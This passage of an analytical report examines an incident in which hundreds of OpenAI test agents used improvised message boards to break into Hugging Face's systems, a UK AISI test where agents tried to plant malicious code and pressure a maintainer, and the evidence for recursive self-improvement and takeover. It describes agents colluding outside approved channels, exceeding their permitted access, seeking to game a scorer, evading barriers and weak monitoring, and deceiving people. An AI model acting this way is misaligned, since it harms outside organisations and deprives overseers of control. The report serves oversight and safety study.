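Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active in the key period and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. The investigators also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave, allowing several per agent.

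| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

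Wijk and colleagues also report that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Judging by the table, agents seldom gave this as a reason for joining the attack, and most expected to find something useful for their own task. But the two motives are hard to separate because the agents faced the same obstacle and one discovery could help them all.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A second decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent obeyed. The group rarely restrained its members in this way.

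No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. Only three to six out of about 1,300 considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

### How far to trust these findings

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that they tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions.

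The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents lied. These problems matter more for the table of reasons than for the number of agents on the board, which the investigators could check by tracing messages to the transcripts.

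The transcripts also come only from agents that used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, these 1,200 were at most 6% of them. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents that had already joined a group that was mostly cheating, and it doesn't show that nine in ten OpenAI agents would attack a company given the chance.

### Coordination: copies that should have stayed apart

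OpenAI needed the agents to work independently, so their cooperation was collusion. The attack passes the removal test for a coordination failure, because it would not have happened as it did if each agent had worked only on its own task. Helping the agents cooperate better would have made things worse.

It was also a correlated failure. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and its copies repeatedly set up message boards. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, but OpenAI wiped their board on 6 July when it replaced the system that held it. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July and were exchanging messages on a new board within about 20 hours. About five hours later, an agent that knew nothing of this board started another, which became the main one. Deleting a board did little good because the copies shared a tendency to build another.

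The attack itself spread more like a cascade. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one showed that it could read Hugging Face's private data, after which the share rose quickly to over 90%.

### Capability: what the group added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Their best argument is that when a risky experiment ended one agent's run, the others could still use what it had discovered. Otherwise the claim rests on their judgement, because they didn't test it by giving a single agent the same work. They also think some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. During the period they studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

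The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence. One agent found the credentials and the first way to read private data, although it seems to have been searching because of a request on the board. A different agent was the first to run commands on the servers. A few agents therefore made the main discoveries, and a single agent with enough time might have made them too.

The advantage of working as a group is clearer in the next stage of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A lone agent could have followed only a few leads in that time, but these agents could divide the work and share each new credential as soon as one of them found it.

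The attack also required individually capable agents. They found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and a thousand agents that couldn't do this would probably not have got far beyond the message board.

### Governance: two weeks of warning

OpenAI owned the agents, ran the test and controlled the computers, so responsibility was much clearer than in the flour order. It also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

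On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the system that held the board. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were.

The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so although human overseers often can't keep up with agents, that doesn't explain this failure. OpenAI didn't discover its part in the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. By then its agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems.

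OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, which made sense in a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities. But it also monitored agents' reasoning much less in research runs like this one than in employees' use of coding agents, and the test didn't require that. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so catching the same behaviour again would be an easier test than catching something new.

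The attorney general of Alabama has opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Sabin.

### Which missing safeguard would have been enough?

Removing the impossible tasks would have removed most of the motive. But it is hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited until somebody manages it, and OpenAI says it can't keep every broken task out of training runs on this scale. It would be easier to let agents report that a task seems impossible and stop without penalty, though some might still cheat.

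A perfect barrier between the agents and the internet would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI did have barriers, but the agents got past them. OpenAI is now adding several independent barriers, so that a single unknown flaw is less likely to let agents reach the internet, but no company can be sure it has found every way out.

Better instructions might have helped a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions its customers get. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by as much as a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents would have done less damage, but they might still have broken in, since only two made the first breakthroughs at Hugging Face. It's also unclear how well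 the instructions would work on an agent with hundreds of peers urging it on.

*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. This is more precise than making agents suspicious in general, which Anthropic's experiments suggest would make them ignore good information too. The training might have helped when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and another responded by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the table gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. Many of the others probably needed no instruction, because they could see an opportunity on the board and take it.

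Stopping the test on 27 June would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, but only if it had stayed stopped. In early July, OpenAI paused the tests, fixed one flaw and restarted, and the agents were soon writing to one another again. OpenAI would have had to keep the tests off until somebody understood the messages and a monitor could catch new ones.

OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after a severe alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

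### Did training agents to cooperate cause this?

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident. Two of them, cheating to earn rewards and persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, can occur in a single agent. The other two are unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals.

OpenAI traces the communication partly to training. It trains its models to split up work among subagents, which communicate through an official tool, and believes the models carried this habit over to situations where they had no such tool and weren't supposed to cooperate. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common.

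The evidence also fits another explanation. During training, agents also learned to probe the systems around them for shortcuts, and they sometimes earned rewards for it. A stuck agent that finds a note from another agent has good reason to answer, even if nobody has trained it in teamwork. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they learned to work with subagents, then give both the impossible tasks.

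Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where agents use the others' discoveries while working only for themselves. This gives OpenAI's view some support. ExploitGym scored each agent separately, so a selfish agent had reason to free-ride. Subagents usually work towards a shared result and have no such reason, so a model trained as a subagent might well keep contributing out of habit.

### Would single agents have done the same?

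Some agents had already done similar things on a smaller scale. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file used a stranger's exposed credentials to look for it on Hugging Face. In another training task, an agent took full control of a machine to change the time shown on a social media post, and earned a reward for doing so. Neither agent seems to have needed help from a group.

The number of agents also matters, since rare attacks, like rare errors, become likely in a large enough group. If, for illustration, only one agent in 10,000 would attack an outside company on its own initiative, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so. Keeping the agents apart would therefore not make an attack unlikely. But the company would face about two attackers on average, each with only its own discoveries to work from, whereas Hugging Face faced about 700 that shared everything.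 Some agents acting alone would probably have tried to get into Hugging Face, and one might have succeeded, but a breach this fast and wide would have been much less likely.

### The Mythos 5 incident in Britain

Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents it was testing access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

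Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. All 19 came from 10 of the 122 runs. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into accepting it.

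This incident shows that agents can act against outsiders without a swarm of hundreds. It is weaker evidence about agents working entirely alone, because Wijk and colleagues, citing AISI's report, note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

The two incidents also differ in how the agents treated people. Agents in the British test tried to deceive a maintainer, while the much larger OpenAI group would not send even a polite email to a dataset's owner. The difference may come from the models, or from the one agent that happened to use its veto. In the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, by contrast, human hackers directed the attack.

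## Recursive self-improvement and the singularity: the models and their evidence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned a lot from one another within days, but the language models they ran on stayed the same. In recursive self-improvement, the models themselves get better, because each generation of AI helps build the next.

### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this assumes each new machine can design a better one.

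Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought people could not foresee what would follow. He named large computer networks as one place where such intelligence might arise, and some researchers still expect an intelligence explosion to come from interaction among many agents.

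In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed at which a system improves as the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with the AI's ability. Bostrom also argued that a very capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

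This history contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI speeds up AI research. The second is that the speed-up sustains itself, so that progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or computers. The third is that the process ends in a system people can't control. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine's ability to design better machines, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that even fully automated research might not accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

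The meaning of "explosion" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to mean years of progress compressed into months or less.

### The growth model

Economists model the loop with an equation they first used for technology in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is

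g = c·R^a·A^(−b).

The constant c sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, since doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find, since each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^b.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows. If b = 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. AI companies have avoided this by hiring people and buying computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.

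Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

g = c·A^(a−b),

with a new constant c. Growth speeds up as the software improves if a is larger than b, and slows down if a is smaller.

Take b = 1 and a = 1.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, which is 13% less time. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, all the doublings together take

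1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7.

A doubles infinitely many times within 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, so it becomes infinite at the end of that period. With a = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so A keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
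| Length of the tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 50 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| A becomes infinite | Never | Never | After 3.9 years |

The table depends only on a − b, so a = 0.7 with b = 0.5 would give the same last column. That result therefore doesn't require a value of a above 1, which may seem odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, when in practice they often duplicate one another's work. The table is also very sensitive to a − b, and raising a from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a million-fold improvement from half a century to under four years.

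### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In the last column of the table, the fortieth doubling would take about 20 hours and the sixtieth a little over an hour, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Some factor the equation leaves out must therefore limit growth long before it becomes infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model stops working, and Ord recommends doing the same for AI. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor many people associate with the singularity, doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

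Ord's contribution is to account for how long each trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, each of which involves designing, training and deploying a new system. If each step takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord proves that, however large the finite improvement from each step, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.

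This does not rule out growth faster than any exponential. If each monthly step squared the system's level, a level of 2 would reach 65,536 after four months, though it would still never become infinite.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through three phases. Progress would first speed up as AI replaced slow human steps, then settle at a high but steady growth rate once the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the data. In this account, the model in which a is greater than b might describe the first phase well, and that phase could still cover a very large range of abilities.

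He also warns that some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task became infinite, it would only mean the system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

### The 2026 estimates

Whether growth accelerates depends on r = a/b, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of software, which is more than enough to double research effort again.

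Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025). The central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three fields gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

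That calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that computing power and data never run short. Two of the three estimates also have ranges that extend well below 1. All three are based on years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from greater computing power.

Tadepalli models AI progress without assuming full automation. He divides it into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. In a laboratory where AI can run experiments but people have to choose them, greater efficiency alone would leave research limited by how fast people choose. If AI learned to choose as well but became no more efficient, the same computers would have to do both jobs, and total research would hardly rise. A self-sustaining acceleration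 therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli models the returns to each separately.

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns are less intuitive. Suppose AI labour were free and unlimited. Research would still have a ceiling, because L human researchers would have to do the remaining share of tasks, 1 − α. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can replace another, the ceiling is

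L/(1 − α)^2.56.

If the human share fell from 20% to 10%, the ceiling would rise almost sixfold. Capability returns are the number of times this ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The table compares his two estimates with others he collects. Each has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
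| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns to research, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Returns to research, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Returns to research, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Capability seems to be growing fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, but existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

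The capability figure also depends on the bold assumption that AI research tasks have the same mix of lengths as the 96 tasks in METR's tests. Tadepalli uses METR's tasks because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. From their lengths, he infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Real research may contain many more long or vague tasks than METR's tests do.

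Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is already strong enough only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach 15% a point, it would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

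According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point seems to be worth more than it used to be. The paper's result is compatible with Tadepalli's, since his condition is about where the trend leads and the paper's result is about how strong the loop has been so far.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power too. If a laboratory's computers can run 100 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers could choose better experiments but couldn't run more than 100. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's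 research computing power in 2024, while the final training of its models used 10%.

This limit is looser if small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and AI might get better at this. But many improvements show their value only at scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot when computing power is plentiful but only a little when it is scarce.

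One of Tadepalli's sources accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in software efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contributed 2,700-fold. Without those changes, the gain would have been about 2.6-fold. If future improvements depend on scale as heavily, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would soon run out of useful things to discover. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic reading, that companies had little reason to look for methods that work well on small computers because they expected to have ever larger ones.

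Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his 49% is probably too high if that need seriously limits progress. Companies could ease the limit by spending their revenue on more computers. This is also a feedback loop, but it can run only as fast as chips and data centres are built.

### How much AI research AI can do

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. An AXRP interview with one of METR's researchers (*47*, 2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks. METR says the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

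The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. To calculate capability returns, Tadepalli assumes that horizons double every 131 days, which is about sevenfold growth a year. Tenfold growth would raise those returns by about a fifth if nothing else changed, but it would hardly affect his conclusion because efficiency is the tighter limit.

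Recursive self-improvement would make horizons grow faster, but so would a new training method backed by more computing power, and companies have had both. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to better software. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI can do longer tasks, but weak evidence that AI is causing its own improvement. The tests also favour tasks whose answers a program can check. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is short for a research project.

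Tests of AI's research ability have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in AI companies' reports on their models, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solves few complex debugging problems. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses both in AI's choice of ideas and in how it carried them out. They also caution that benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real model.

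Other results are similarly mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts have, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

### Faster research inside the companies

AI companies report large increases in their own use of AI for research and coding. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

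These figures are better evidence of how much companies use AI than of how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Such self-reports can also be badly wrong. An influential 2025 study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, even though they believed it had sped them up.

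The claim that AI speeds up AI research is therefore well supported, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Evidence that the speed-up is self-reinforcing is much harder to find. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) looked for it in 90 published studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the improvements, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results.

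A better final system doesn't prove that the process of improvement got better. Suppose an agent rewrites its own improvement procedure over ten rounds while its score on a coding test rises from 40% to 70%. The original procedure, left unchanged, might have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to give the first and the tenth procedure the same starting agent and budget, and compare what each produces. Chen and colleagues found that four of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure made this comparison.

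In one of the studies they describe, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements. The audit shows that most published claims of recursion rest on weak tests, but it covers only published research, so it can't rule out that a company is keeping a working loop private.

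### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at leading companies found explosive growth more believable than academics did. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research to themselves, which would make an acceleration in AI progress harder for outsiders to notice.

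The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, partly through workshops on self-improving AI and partly through personal contacts, and most did not take part. The interviews are also more than a year old. In another study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of one measure of AI progress would triple by 2029, while people with a strong record in forecasting gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His forecast is about full automation, though, which might not be enough for an explosion.

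### Do diminishing returns rule it out?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad argues that researchers have little reason to expect the growth an intelligence explosion would need. Good ideas usually become harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last, and limits in one part of a system soon slow progress in another. He adds that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders need to provide unusually strong evidence for it.

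The exponent b in the growth model already accounts for the first point. Progress depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for diminishing returns, as it did for computer chips, a standard example of such returns. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of components on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or a little over four doublings of effort. In the same period the number of components doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have sped up despite the falling returns. But the study's measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less.

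Thorstad's argument is stronger against a long explosion than a short one. For AI to accelerate far beyond human ability, r must stay above 1 through many doublings, under conditions that no historical data cover. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. But even if the acceleration stopped after eight or nine doublings, progress could by then be ten times as fast.

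### From fast progress to loss of control

The growth equation doesn't include what an AI system is trained to do or whether people can correct it, so an explosion could in principle produce a very capable system that does what its owners want. Chan and colleagues give a more indirect reason for concern. They argue that fast progress would leave less time to find and fix problems, while the people overseeing the research would understand less and less of it. Ord adds that each new model might be so much more capable than the last that society would miss the chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate models. AI might also speed up safety research, but some precautions depend on slower processes such as making laws, building factories and exercising human judgement.

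Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses the argument about control to challenge the idea of an intelligence explosion. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, so does an AI that could build one. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts to take apart the paper-clip AI's hardware and resists when its maker tries to switch it off. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if the goal counts only the clips that a system makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib speaks of an AI's fears and reasons, but says his argument needs only systems that act as if they had them.

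Salib concludes that a system of roughly human ability would understand the danger but not yet know how to align a successor, so progress would pause at about that level if the decision were left to AI. The argument fails if the AI doesn't recognise the danger, or if it learns to give a successor its own goals. Competition could also force AI systems to improve, as it does with companies, though he thinks they could make binding agreements more easily than people can.

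The weak point in Salib's argument is the phrase "if AI had its way". In the loop that companies are building, people decide to train the next model and assign AI to the work, and they can retrain a model that refuses. His argument therefore applies mainly to a system that has already escaped human direction. An AI with the fears he describes might also keep working on its successor and secretly pass on its own goals. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because a single misaligned system could corrupt every later system.

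## How the two families of threat model compare

AI could cause harm that nobody intended, whether a misaligned system secretly shapes its successors or twelve fleets of vans get stuck at a bridge. But these two harms depend on different assumptions. The table compares threat models for networks of agents with the classic account of recursive self-improvement, in which an intelligence explosion ends with a system that people can't control.

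| | Networks of agents | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| How many actors? | At least two agents, often with different owners | One company could be enough |
| How able must the AI be? | Today's agents can already do harm on a small scale | Able to do nearly all AI research |
| Must progress speed up? | No | Yes |
| Must any system have a harmful goal? | No | Not for the explosion, but usually for the takeover |
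| How fast does the harm arrive? | In anything from seconds to decades | After months or years of faster progress, perhaps suddenly |
| Can people undo it? | Usually, so far, but a slow loss of control might be permanent | Probably not, if the system can resist correction |

### What each family assumes

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explicitly assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will stay slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. He argues that AI could still cause a catastrophe through a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse, because harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could do far more damage together than separately. If a cyberattack closes half of a city's hospitals, for example, false reports about which ones are open will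 lead to more deaths than they would on a normal day.

The classic account of an intelligence explosion contradicts all three assumptions. But Bales offers his model as one plausible future and notes that his assumptions might hold only for a short period, so both accounts could be true of the same century. Most threat models for networks also rest on weaker assumptions than his. For example, the twelve routing agents would jam the bridge whether AI progress was slow or explosive.

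The two families differ most in the AI's goals. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills people so that nobody can switch it off. The agents in the traffic jam and the flour order were only trying to get a quick delivery or a low price. But an intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first.

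Whether people can undo the harm depends largely on who controls the computers. In the July attack, the agents set up a group of self-restarting programs on 11 of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main groups of servers, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the incident's investigators, but even that didn't stop the agents. Something at OpenAI that the investigators couldn't explain stopped most of them. Recovery would be much harder if agents had also compromised a company's monitoring and the training of its next model.

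### Sudden and slow catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The damage could come from one abrupt event (a decisive catastrophe) or from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some further event causes a collapse (an accumulative catastrophe).

Her example of the second kind is set in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

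An accumulative catastrophe requires damage to outpace repair for a long time. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and AI lowers that limit by 5% a year. After ten years the limit is 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60, so a shock of 70 that the society would once have survived now causes a collapse. But if people repaired each year's damage, the limit would stay at 100. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but doesn't estimate how close any society is to its limit.

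Decisive catastrophes correspond only loosely to self-improvement, and accumulative ones to networks. Two countries' automated defence systems could start a war over a false alarm in minutes, with no self-improvement involved. An intelligence explosion could also cause damage gradually. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A long series of inventions like this could wear a society down without a single decisive event. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either definition well, because people could lose control of their future without any collapse.

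### Two different gaps in the evidence

Groups of agents have already caused harm, both in experiments and in the attack on Hugging Face. These harms were small compared with a catastrophe. The agents in that attack ran code on 41 servers, and the attack was over within days. Predicting a catastrophe from these cases requires assuming that the same mechanisms would work with many more agents, in more important systems, without anyone stopping them in time. Nobody has tested that assumption, and most of the experiments used conflicts or temptations that researchers had set up.

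Researchers can measure the inputs to self-improvement, such as how much research AI does and how long its tasks are, but they have to infer from growth models whether progress will keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. So nobody has yet observed the central mechanism, even on a small scale.

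Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity," and reports that Elon Musk agrees. The article notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Altman and Musk seem to mean that AI now helps to build better AI, which is true but could continue for years without an intelligence explosion.

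On the other side, El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of speculation had produced no example of sustained self-improvement. He notes that humans came up with all the major new designs of 2023 to 2025. He also compares annual spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion, with scores on a widely used knowledge test, where the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is weak because gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. His point that humans do the research was stronger, but it is becoming outdated as AI takes on more of the work, though this still isn't sustained self-improvement.

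The basic mechanism is better supported by evidence for networks, but self-improvement would need fewer further steps to cause a catastrophe. A long intelligence explosion would, almost by definition, produce AI far more capable than people, and one serious failure to control it would then be enough. Even a thousand more network failures on the scale of a traffic jam wouldn't threaten humanity unless something connected them.

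### What would count against each

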